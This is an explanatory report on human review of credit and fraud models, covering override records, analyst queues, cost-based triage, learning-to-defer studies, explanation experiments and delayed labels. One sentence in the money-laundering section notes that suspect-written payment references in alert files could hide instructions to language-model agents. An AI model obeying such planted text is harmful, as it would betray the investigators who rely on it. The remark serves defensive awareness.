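The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a circular in 2022 stating that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if that was not the real reason. Such guidance can change quickly, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single day in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons is more durable because Congress wrote it into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

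### Overrides and discrimination

An underwriter can correct a model's unfairness by overriding it. A recent immigrant may score badly because the credit bureau has no record of loans repaid abroad. An underwriter who approves the loan after looking at years of rent payments is using relevant evidence that the model lacked. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators who had both more information and the model's explanations showed less gender bias.

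An officer's discretion can also make decisions unfair even when the model treats applicants alike. An officer may ask one applicant to explain a missed payment and refuse another without asking. Paravisini and Schoar suggest that a visible score might discourage committee members from overstating the creditworthiness of their friends and relatives. It can do that only if somebody notices when members override the score.

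Suppose 2,000 applicants from each of two groups fall short of the cut-off, and officers approve some of them anyway.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants below the cut-off | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved by override | 400 (20%) | 100 (5%) |
| Defaults among those approved | 48 (12%) | 4 (4%) |

The difference in approval rates does not prove discrimination, because applicants in group A may have offered better evidence. The default rates make that explanation less likely. Overrides for group A lost an average of €96 per loan, while those for group B earned €168, which suggests that officers demanded more from group B. But officers might have applied the same standard to both groups, and group B might have included a few exceptionally safe applicants who lowered its average default rate. To check, an auditor would have to compare the weakest applicants whom officers approved in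 each group, and the loan files would need to show which applicants these were.

The lender therefore needs to keep the score and data as the officer saw them, the model version, the cut-off, the recommendation, the final terms, and the officer's reason and supporting evidence. It also needs to keep the cases in which the officer could have overridden the model but did not, and record who was asked for more documents. If it kept only the overrides, it would have a record of an immigrant whose rent payments persuaded an officer, but would miss a similar applicant whom nobody asked about rent. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant, which may be too short to see how a five-year loan turns out.

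American mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race and sex, but Regulation B generally bars other consumer lenders from asking. Those lenders can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in the estimates tend to make differences between groups look smaller than they are.

The law on such gaps is less settled than the law on reasons. Regulation B has long allowed for liability when a neutral policy harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing this test, arguing that the Act does not authorise it, so lenders need to check the current text to know which statistical gaps they must justify under federal credit law. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted such claims for mortgages under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's proposal did not permit officers to treat similar applicants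 differently because of their race or sex. Discretionary overrides make such discrimination easy to commit, and it is hard to detect if lenders keep no records.

In his interview with Arizona State University, Lu recommends that banks decide who may override a model and under what conditions, then regularly review how those decisions affect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Approving a random sample of applicants who fall just short of the cut-off would help banks detect wrongful refusals. If those from one group repaid more often than those from another, the bank would have evidence of unequal treatment that it could not get by reviewing its existing loans.

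## Analysts and fraud alerts

A lender can take hours or days to decide on an application, but a card payment in a shop must be approved or declined almost immediately. Fraud teams also face far more suspicious payments than they can check. Time and capacity therefore largely determine what an analyst can contribute, however good the analyst or the classifier is.

### How much time a person has

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe five layers of control, modelled on their industrial partner's system. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status within milliseconds. Simple rules then refuse obvious frauds, and everything else goes through. After that, scoring rules and a classifier compare the payment with the cardholder's history and raise alerts. In the last layer, investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious payments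 and block the cards of those who have been defrauded. People write the rules beforehand and can stop the next fraud on the same card, but nobody looks at a payment before it goes through. Visa calculates its score earlier, during authorisation, but a person has no chance to review the payment then either.

An online retailer has more time to check an order, because it has not yet sent the goods. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a retailer that used a classifier to score each order from 0 to 1,000. The software approved orders below 500, refused those above 617 and sent most of the rest to analysts. An analyst could approve an order, refuse it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

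The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant bank transfers in euros to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. Banks in the euro area have had to offer such transfers since October 2025, and must first check that the recipient's name matches the account number. Ten seconds is enough time to run a classifier and show a warning on the customer's phone, but not for an analyst to read the file, so in practice the bank's software sends or rejects the transfer.

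Britain has given banks more time to check suspicious transfers. A transfer must normally arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank may hold it until the end of the fourth business day after the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the payer and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. The bank must have those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. A high fraud score without a stated reason would probably be a weak basis for a delay.

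Money-laundering investigations are even slower, because the money has usually moved already and the bank must decide whether to report a customer. American banks normally have 30 days to file a report after they detect facts that may justify one.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation | Milliseconds | Write the rules; block the card later |
| EU instant transfer | 10 seconds | Write the rules; try to recover the money later |
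| Online order | Until the goods leave | Examine the order; contact the customer |
| Suspicious UK transfer | Up to four business days | Contact the customer or the police |
| Money-laundering alert | Days or weeks | Trace accounts and payments; write a report |

### A queue in the right order

An analyst who can check 100 alerts a day needs the classifier to rank the most likely frauds in the top 100. The usual measure of this ranking is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked alerts that are fraudulent, where k is the number the analyst can check. If 40 of the top 100 alerts are frauds, precision at 100 is 40%.

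A classifier with a higher AUC can have lower precision among the payments that analysts check. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. One classifier ranks 50 of the frauds in the top 100 and the other 50 at random among the rest. Its AUC is about 0.75 and its precision at 100 is 50%. A second classifier ranks 5,000 honest payments first, followed by all 100 frauds. Its AUC is 0.95, but analysts who check its top 100 find no fraud. The second classifier would be better for a team that could check 5,100 payments.

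Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count cards as well as payments, because one phone call can settle every suspicious payment on a card. If the top ten alerts are all fraudulent payments on one stolen card, precision at k = 10 is 100%, but the investigators have found only one victim. The researchers also warn that investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false.

The analyst can see from the ranking of alerts where to start, but she also needs a lead to check, such as "first order from this device, and the delivery address matches three refused orders". Classifiers already use such facts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues list the customer's average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of the last purchases. A fact the analyst can verify with a phone call is more useful than one that only had a large effect on the score.

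### When an alert is worth a review

Suppose a review costs €5 and always saves the full amount if the payment is fraudulent. A review of a payment of amount A with fraud probability p is worthwhile when

p × A > €5

The probability p must be above 25% for a €20 payment, 2.5% for €200 and 0.25% for €2,000. If reviewers catch only half of the frauds, each threshold doubles. Because p must match the actual frequency of fraud, a team that trained its classifier on a reduced set of honest payments has to correct the scores first.

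Ranking alerts by probability and ranking them by expected loss can give opposite orders.

| Alert | Amount | Fraud probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €50 | 80% | €40 |
| B | €400 | 30% | €120 |
| C | €5,000 | 4% | €200 |

All three alerts are worth the €5 cost of a review. If the analyst has time for only one, A is the most likely to be fraud, but C has the highest expected loss. Reviewing C saves five times as much on average as reviewing A, although the analyst finds nothing in 24 of every 25 such reviews. A manager who judges the team by precision at k will push analysts to choose A.

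When some reviews take longer than others, the team should rank alerts by expected loss per minute of review. If C needs an hour and alerts like B need ten minutes each, an hour spent on six alerts like B saves an average of €720. The transaction amount can also understate the possible loss, because a thief may test a stolen card with a €2 purchase before spending the rest of its limit.

None of this fully applies to money laundering. The bank doesn't lose the laundered sum, launderers split large sums into small ones, and the law requires a bank to report a customer it suspects, whatever the review costs.

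### Which analyst gets which alert

The general rule for deferral sends each case to whoever is most likely to get it right. Leitão and colleagues point out that if one analyst is better than the others at everything, this rule sends her every case. She can't review them all, so she should get the cases the others are most likely to get wrong.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more alert, and the table shows the expected cost of their errors.

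| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual gift-card order | €10 | €15 |
| Possible account takeover | €30 | €90 |

Ana is better than Ben at handling both alerts. Software that assigns each alert in queue order to the best available analyst gives her the gift-card order and leaves the takeover to Ben, at a total cost of €100. Swapping the two assignments reduces the total to €45.

DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework", does this for whole batches of alerts. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe how it works:

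1. Train a classifier on past alerts to estimate the chance of fraud.
2. Train a second model on the analysts' past decisions to estimate each analyst's chance of being right about a given alert. The analyst's identity is one of the inputs, so one decision per alert is enough.
3. In both steps, give more weight to past alerts on which an error would cost more.
4. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, search for the assignment with the best total, given how many alerts each analyst can take that day.

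The second step eases the shortage of training data that makes learning to defer difficult. The fourth step lets a manager change the limits when someone is ill, without retraining anything.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. In one scenario, they treated missing a fraud as about 17.5 times as bad as refusing an honest applicant.

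| Who decides the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts, in missed frauds |
|---|---|
| Nobody: refuse them all | 4.79 |
| The classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF's reported reduction in cost averaged 8.4% across six scenarios. However, it was no better than random assignment in the scenario with few alerts and the lowest cost for false positives. In that scenario, the second model was worse than random at ranking the analysts' chances of being right.

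*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark from the same company, Feedzai, gave less encouraging results. It simulated 50 analysts and tested 300 combinations of team, workload and absence. With a mixed team, letting the classifier decide everything gave a loss of 918. Sending suspicious applications to analysts at random reduced the loss to between 746 and 768. Two methods for matching applications to each analyst's strengths did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them. The better of the two methods did beat random assignment when the team consisted only of analysts who relied heavily on the classifier's score, used few facts or were biased against older applicants, perhaps because their errors were easier to predict.

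The analysts in both studies are simulated. A formula sets each analyst's chance of error based on the features of the application and the classifier's score, and a random draw decides whether the analyst errs. Researchers can use such a benchmark to test whether an algorithm recovers a known pattern from limited data, but they can't use it to measure how much a real team would gain, because real analysts talk to each other, learn, get tired and phone customers.

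The way software assigns alerts can also affect analysts' careers. If it sends Ana the hardest alerts, her error rate will rise and Ben's will fall, and a manager who compares the two will misjudge their skill. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some alerts at random, which makes the comparison fairer and provides data for retraining.

### Two experiments with the same analysts

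In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Feedzai researchers Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) also worked with real analysts, asking three professionals to approve or refuse real online orders for which the classifier's prediction was uncertain. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then the score as well, and then also an explanation listing the six features that had affected the score most. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts, new orders and a more realistic design.

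| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to no better than chance. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down again without improving accuracy.

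In their first experiment, Jesus and colleagues selected orders so that half were fraudulent, although the real rate in this range was about 15%. An analyst used to the real rate will approve most doubtful orders, which loses a lot of money when half the orders are fraudulent. The second experiment used the real rate, allowed analysts to escalate orders as they can at work, and used 500 orders for each display instead of 200 or 300. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell which of them reversed the effect of the score.

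Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every order would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did with any display. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the order's value, and a wrongly refused order as costing 0.8 times its value, because some customers pay another way and most come back. If fraudulent and honest orders were equally large, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts lost 9.5% with the order details alone and 8.9% with the score, a difference that chance could explain. The score mainly helped them refuse fewer honest customers, the cheaper error. With explanations they lost between 9.7% and 11.6%, which was not a significant difference either.

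The score's clear benefit was speed, and much of the time saved came from analysts deciding more orders themselves. They escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so the drop in escalations would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order.

The second experiment also included fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp. Analysts noticed that these were poor and felt less sure of their decisions, but performed about as well as with real explanations. Real explanations raised the share of decisions analysts felt sure about from 24% to between 27% and 36%, but did not improve their performance.

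The experiments involved only three analysts, who saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice could explain part of the gain in speed. The experiments also tested only one kind of explanation, a list of six features. In interviews, the analysts said that the lists directed their attention, but they wanted context, such as how the highlighted facts related to the team's past decisions. They also suggested rearranging the screen around those facts so that they would not have to scan the whole order. This would give them something closer to a lead than the lists did, but the experiments did not test it.

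### False alerts in money-laundering monitoring

Alerts about money laundering mostly come from fixed rules, such as one that flags several cash deposits just below a reporting limit, and most do not lead to a report. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, large banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. The share of useful alerts may be somewhat higher, because one report can cover several alerts. The group lobbies for lighter regulation, which gives it a reason to publicise the figure.

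Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports they received. The police may lack the staff to investigate more, so an uninvestigated report isn't necessarily false.

A classifier can help by ranking the alerts that the rules produce. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) added a classifier to a bank's rules, using data on how customers' accounts were connected. It could remove 80% of the false alerts and keep more than 90% of the true ones. If 40 of every 1,000 alerts deserve a report, analysts would review 228 alerts, 36 of which deserve one. Precision would rise from 4% to 16%, but four alerts that deserve a report would go unread. A bank concerned about its duty to report could use the same scores to put low-scoring alerts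 at the back of the queue instead of closing them.

A "true" label means less in money-laundering detection than in card fraud. A cardholder can say whether she made a payment, but a bank rarely learns whether a customer was laundering money, so the label usually records an investigator's decision to file a report. A classifier trained on such labels learns to flag what investigators find suspicious and to miss what they overlook.

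Banks could also give alerts to language models, which can read the notes and correspondence in a file. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that draft suspicious activity reports for an investigator to correct. Drafting comes after triage, though, and a fluent draft may make a weak case look strong. In triage, the models might give the same coarse confidence ratings that Sun, Sun and Geng found on other tasks. If 580 of 1,000 alerts tied for the highest score and analysts could read only 100, they would see a random 100 of the 580. An alert file also contains text that the suspect wrote, such as payment references, which could hide instructions to the model.

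### Labels that arrive late or never

Fraud teams find out whether a classifier was right sooner than lenders do, but not soon enough to keep it fully up to date. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one real system blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had made at least one further transaction within a day. An analyst who returns to a doubtful alert the same evening may therefore have new evidence well before the cardholder complains.

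Online shops often wait longer because their main label is the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller. The cardholder must first notice the payment and dispute it, which can take weeks. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of Microsoft's online sales, uses incomplete records to estimate current conditions. Suppose 40% of chargebacks usually arrive within two weeks. If 20 have arrived for orders placed two weeks ago, the shop can expect about 50 in total. The estimate will be too low if a new kind of fraud takes victims longer to notice.

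A refused payment never leads to a chargeback, so there is little evidence of whether the refusal was right. Lenders have the same selective-labels problem, and comparing decision-makers helps here too. If two analysts are randomly assigned similar alerts and each refuses 20% of the payments, the one whose approvals lead to fewer chargebacks is better at choosing which to refuse.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of label. Investigators' feedback arrives the same day but covers only recent payments on the cards they checked. Delayed labels cover almost all payments but arrive perhaps a month later. By then cardholders have disputed some payments, and the system treats the rest as genuine, so any fraud that nobody noticed enters the training data labelled as genuine.

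Suppose today's feedback covers 600 payments, of which 150 are frauds, and the delayed labels that arrive today cover 200,000 payments from last month, of which 400 are frauds. If the team pools them, the feedback makes up 0.3% of the data, and the classifier mostly learns last month's fraud. If it trains on the feedback alone, the classifier sees hardly any ordinary payments and may judge them badly. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on each set and combine the two:

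combined score = w × feedback score + (1 − w) × delayed score

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same kind of combination, with a weight w between 0 and 1. If a payment fits a scam that began this week, the feedback classifier might give it a 70% probability of fraud and the delayed one 10%. With equal weights, the combined score is 40%, probably enough to put the payment near the top of the queue.

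In an earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found that training two separate classifiers worked best. The later work tested the idea on more than 75 million card payments over three years. To simplify the timing, it assumed that every delayed label arrives after the same number of days and that investigators pick their alerts from a ranking made at the end of the day, although alerts actually arrive all day.

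The combined score is good for ranking payments but is not a probability. A quarter of the feedback payments in the example are frauds, compared with 0.2% of the others, so the feedback classifier's scores will be far too high for ordinary payments. The team would have to recalibrate the combined score before applying a rule such as "review a €200 payment if its fraud probability is above 2.5%".

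### Offenders who adapt

Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their methods in response to a detection system. Radiologists looking for tumours don't face this problem. If a shop reviews only orders above €200, thieves who discover this will order goods for €190. The shop can make its rule harder to learn by also reviewing some smaller orders at random.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks how recent such random checks must be before a bank lets software approve payments alone. He proves that no number of past checks can guarantee today's error rate unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. In his method, the bank therefore works out the highest error rate that is still plausible given the checks, adds an allowance for their age, and automates only if the total is within the bank's error limit.

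Suppose the limit is 1% fraud among approved payments, and the bank assumes that the fraud rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. The table shows how many payments the bank would need to check, finding no fraud, to be 95% confident that the rate is within the limit.

| Average age of the checks | Allowance | Room left under the limit | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.0 points | 1.0% | 299 |
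| 30 days | 0.3 points | 0.7% | 427 |
| 60 days | 0.6 points | 0.4% | 748 |
| 100 days | 1.0 points | 0.0% | No number is enough |

Deng's method needs more checks than this because it guards against error across many thresholds and dates at once. The fraud rate can also be low by count but high by value. If 999 honest payments of €50 and one fraud of €1,000 go through, fraud is 0.1% of the payments but about 2% of the money.

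He tested the method on three public datasets with simulated checks. Assuming no change in fraud, it automated 84% of decisions on one set of online payments. Review work came to 24% of all cases, rather than the remaining 16%, because people also had to check some of the automated decisions. On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, it automated 81% of decisions, and review work came to 43% of cases. Too few checks delayed automation, but too many used up the time it was meant to save.

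The assumption about change is the weak point, because fraudsters can switch methods overnight. Deng shows that if the true rate of change is higher than the bank assumed, the guaranteed limit rises by the difference multiplied by the average age of the checks. In the example, a true rate of 0.03 points a day and checks that are 30 days old would raise the limit from 1% to 1.6%. When the evidence no longer supports automation, his method returns the payments to analysts. During a sudden attack, that could add thousands of reviews on the team's busiest day, and instant transfers would leave no time for review.
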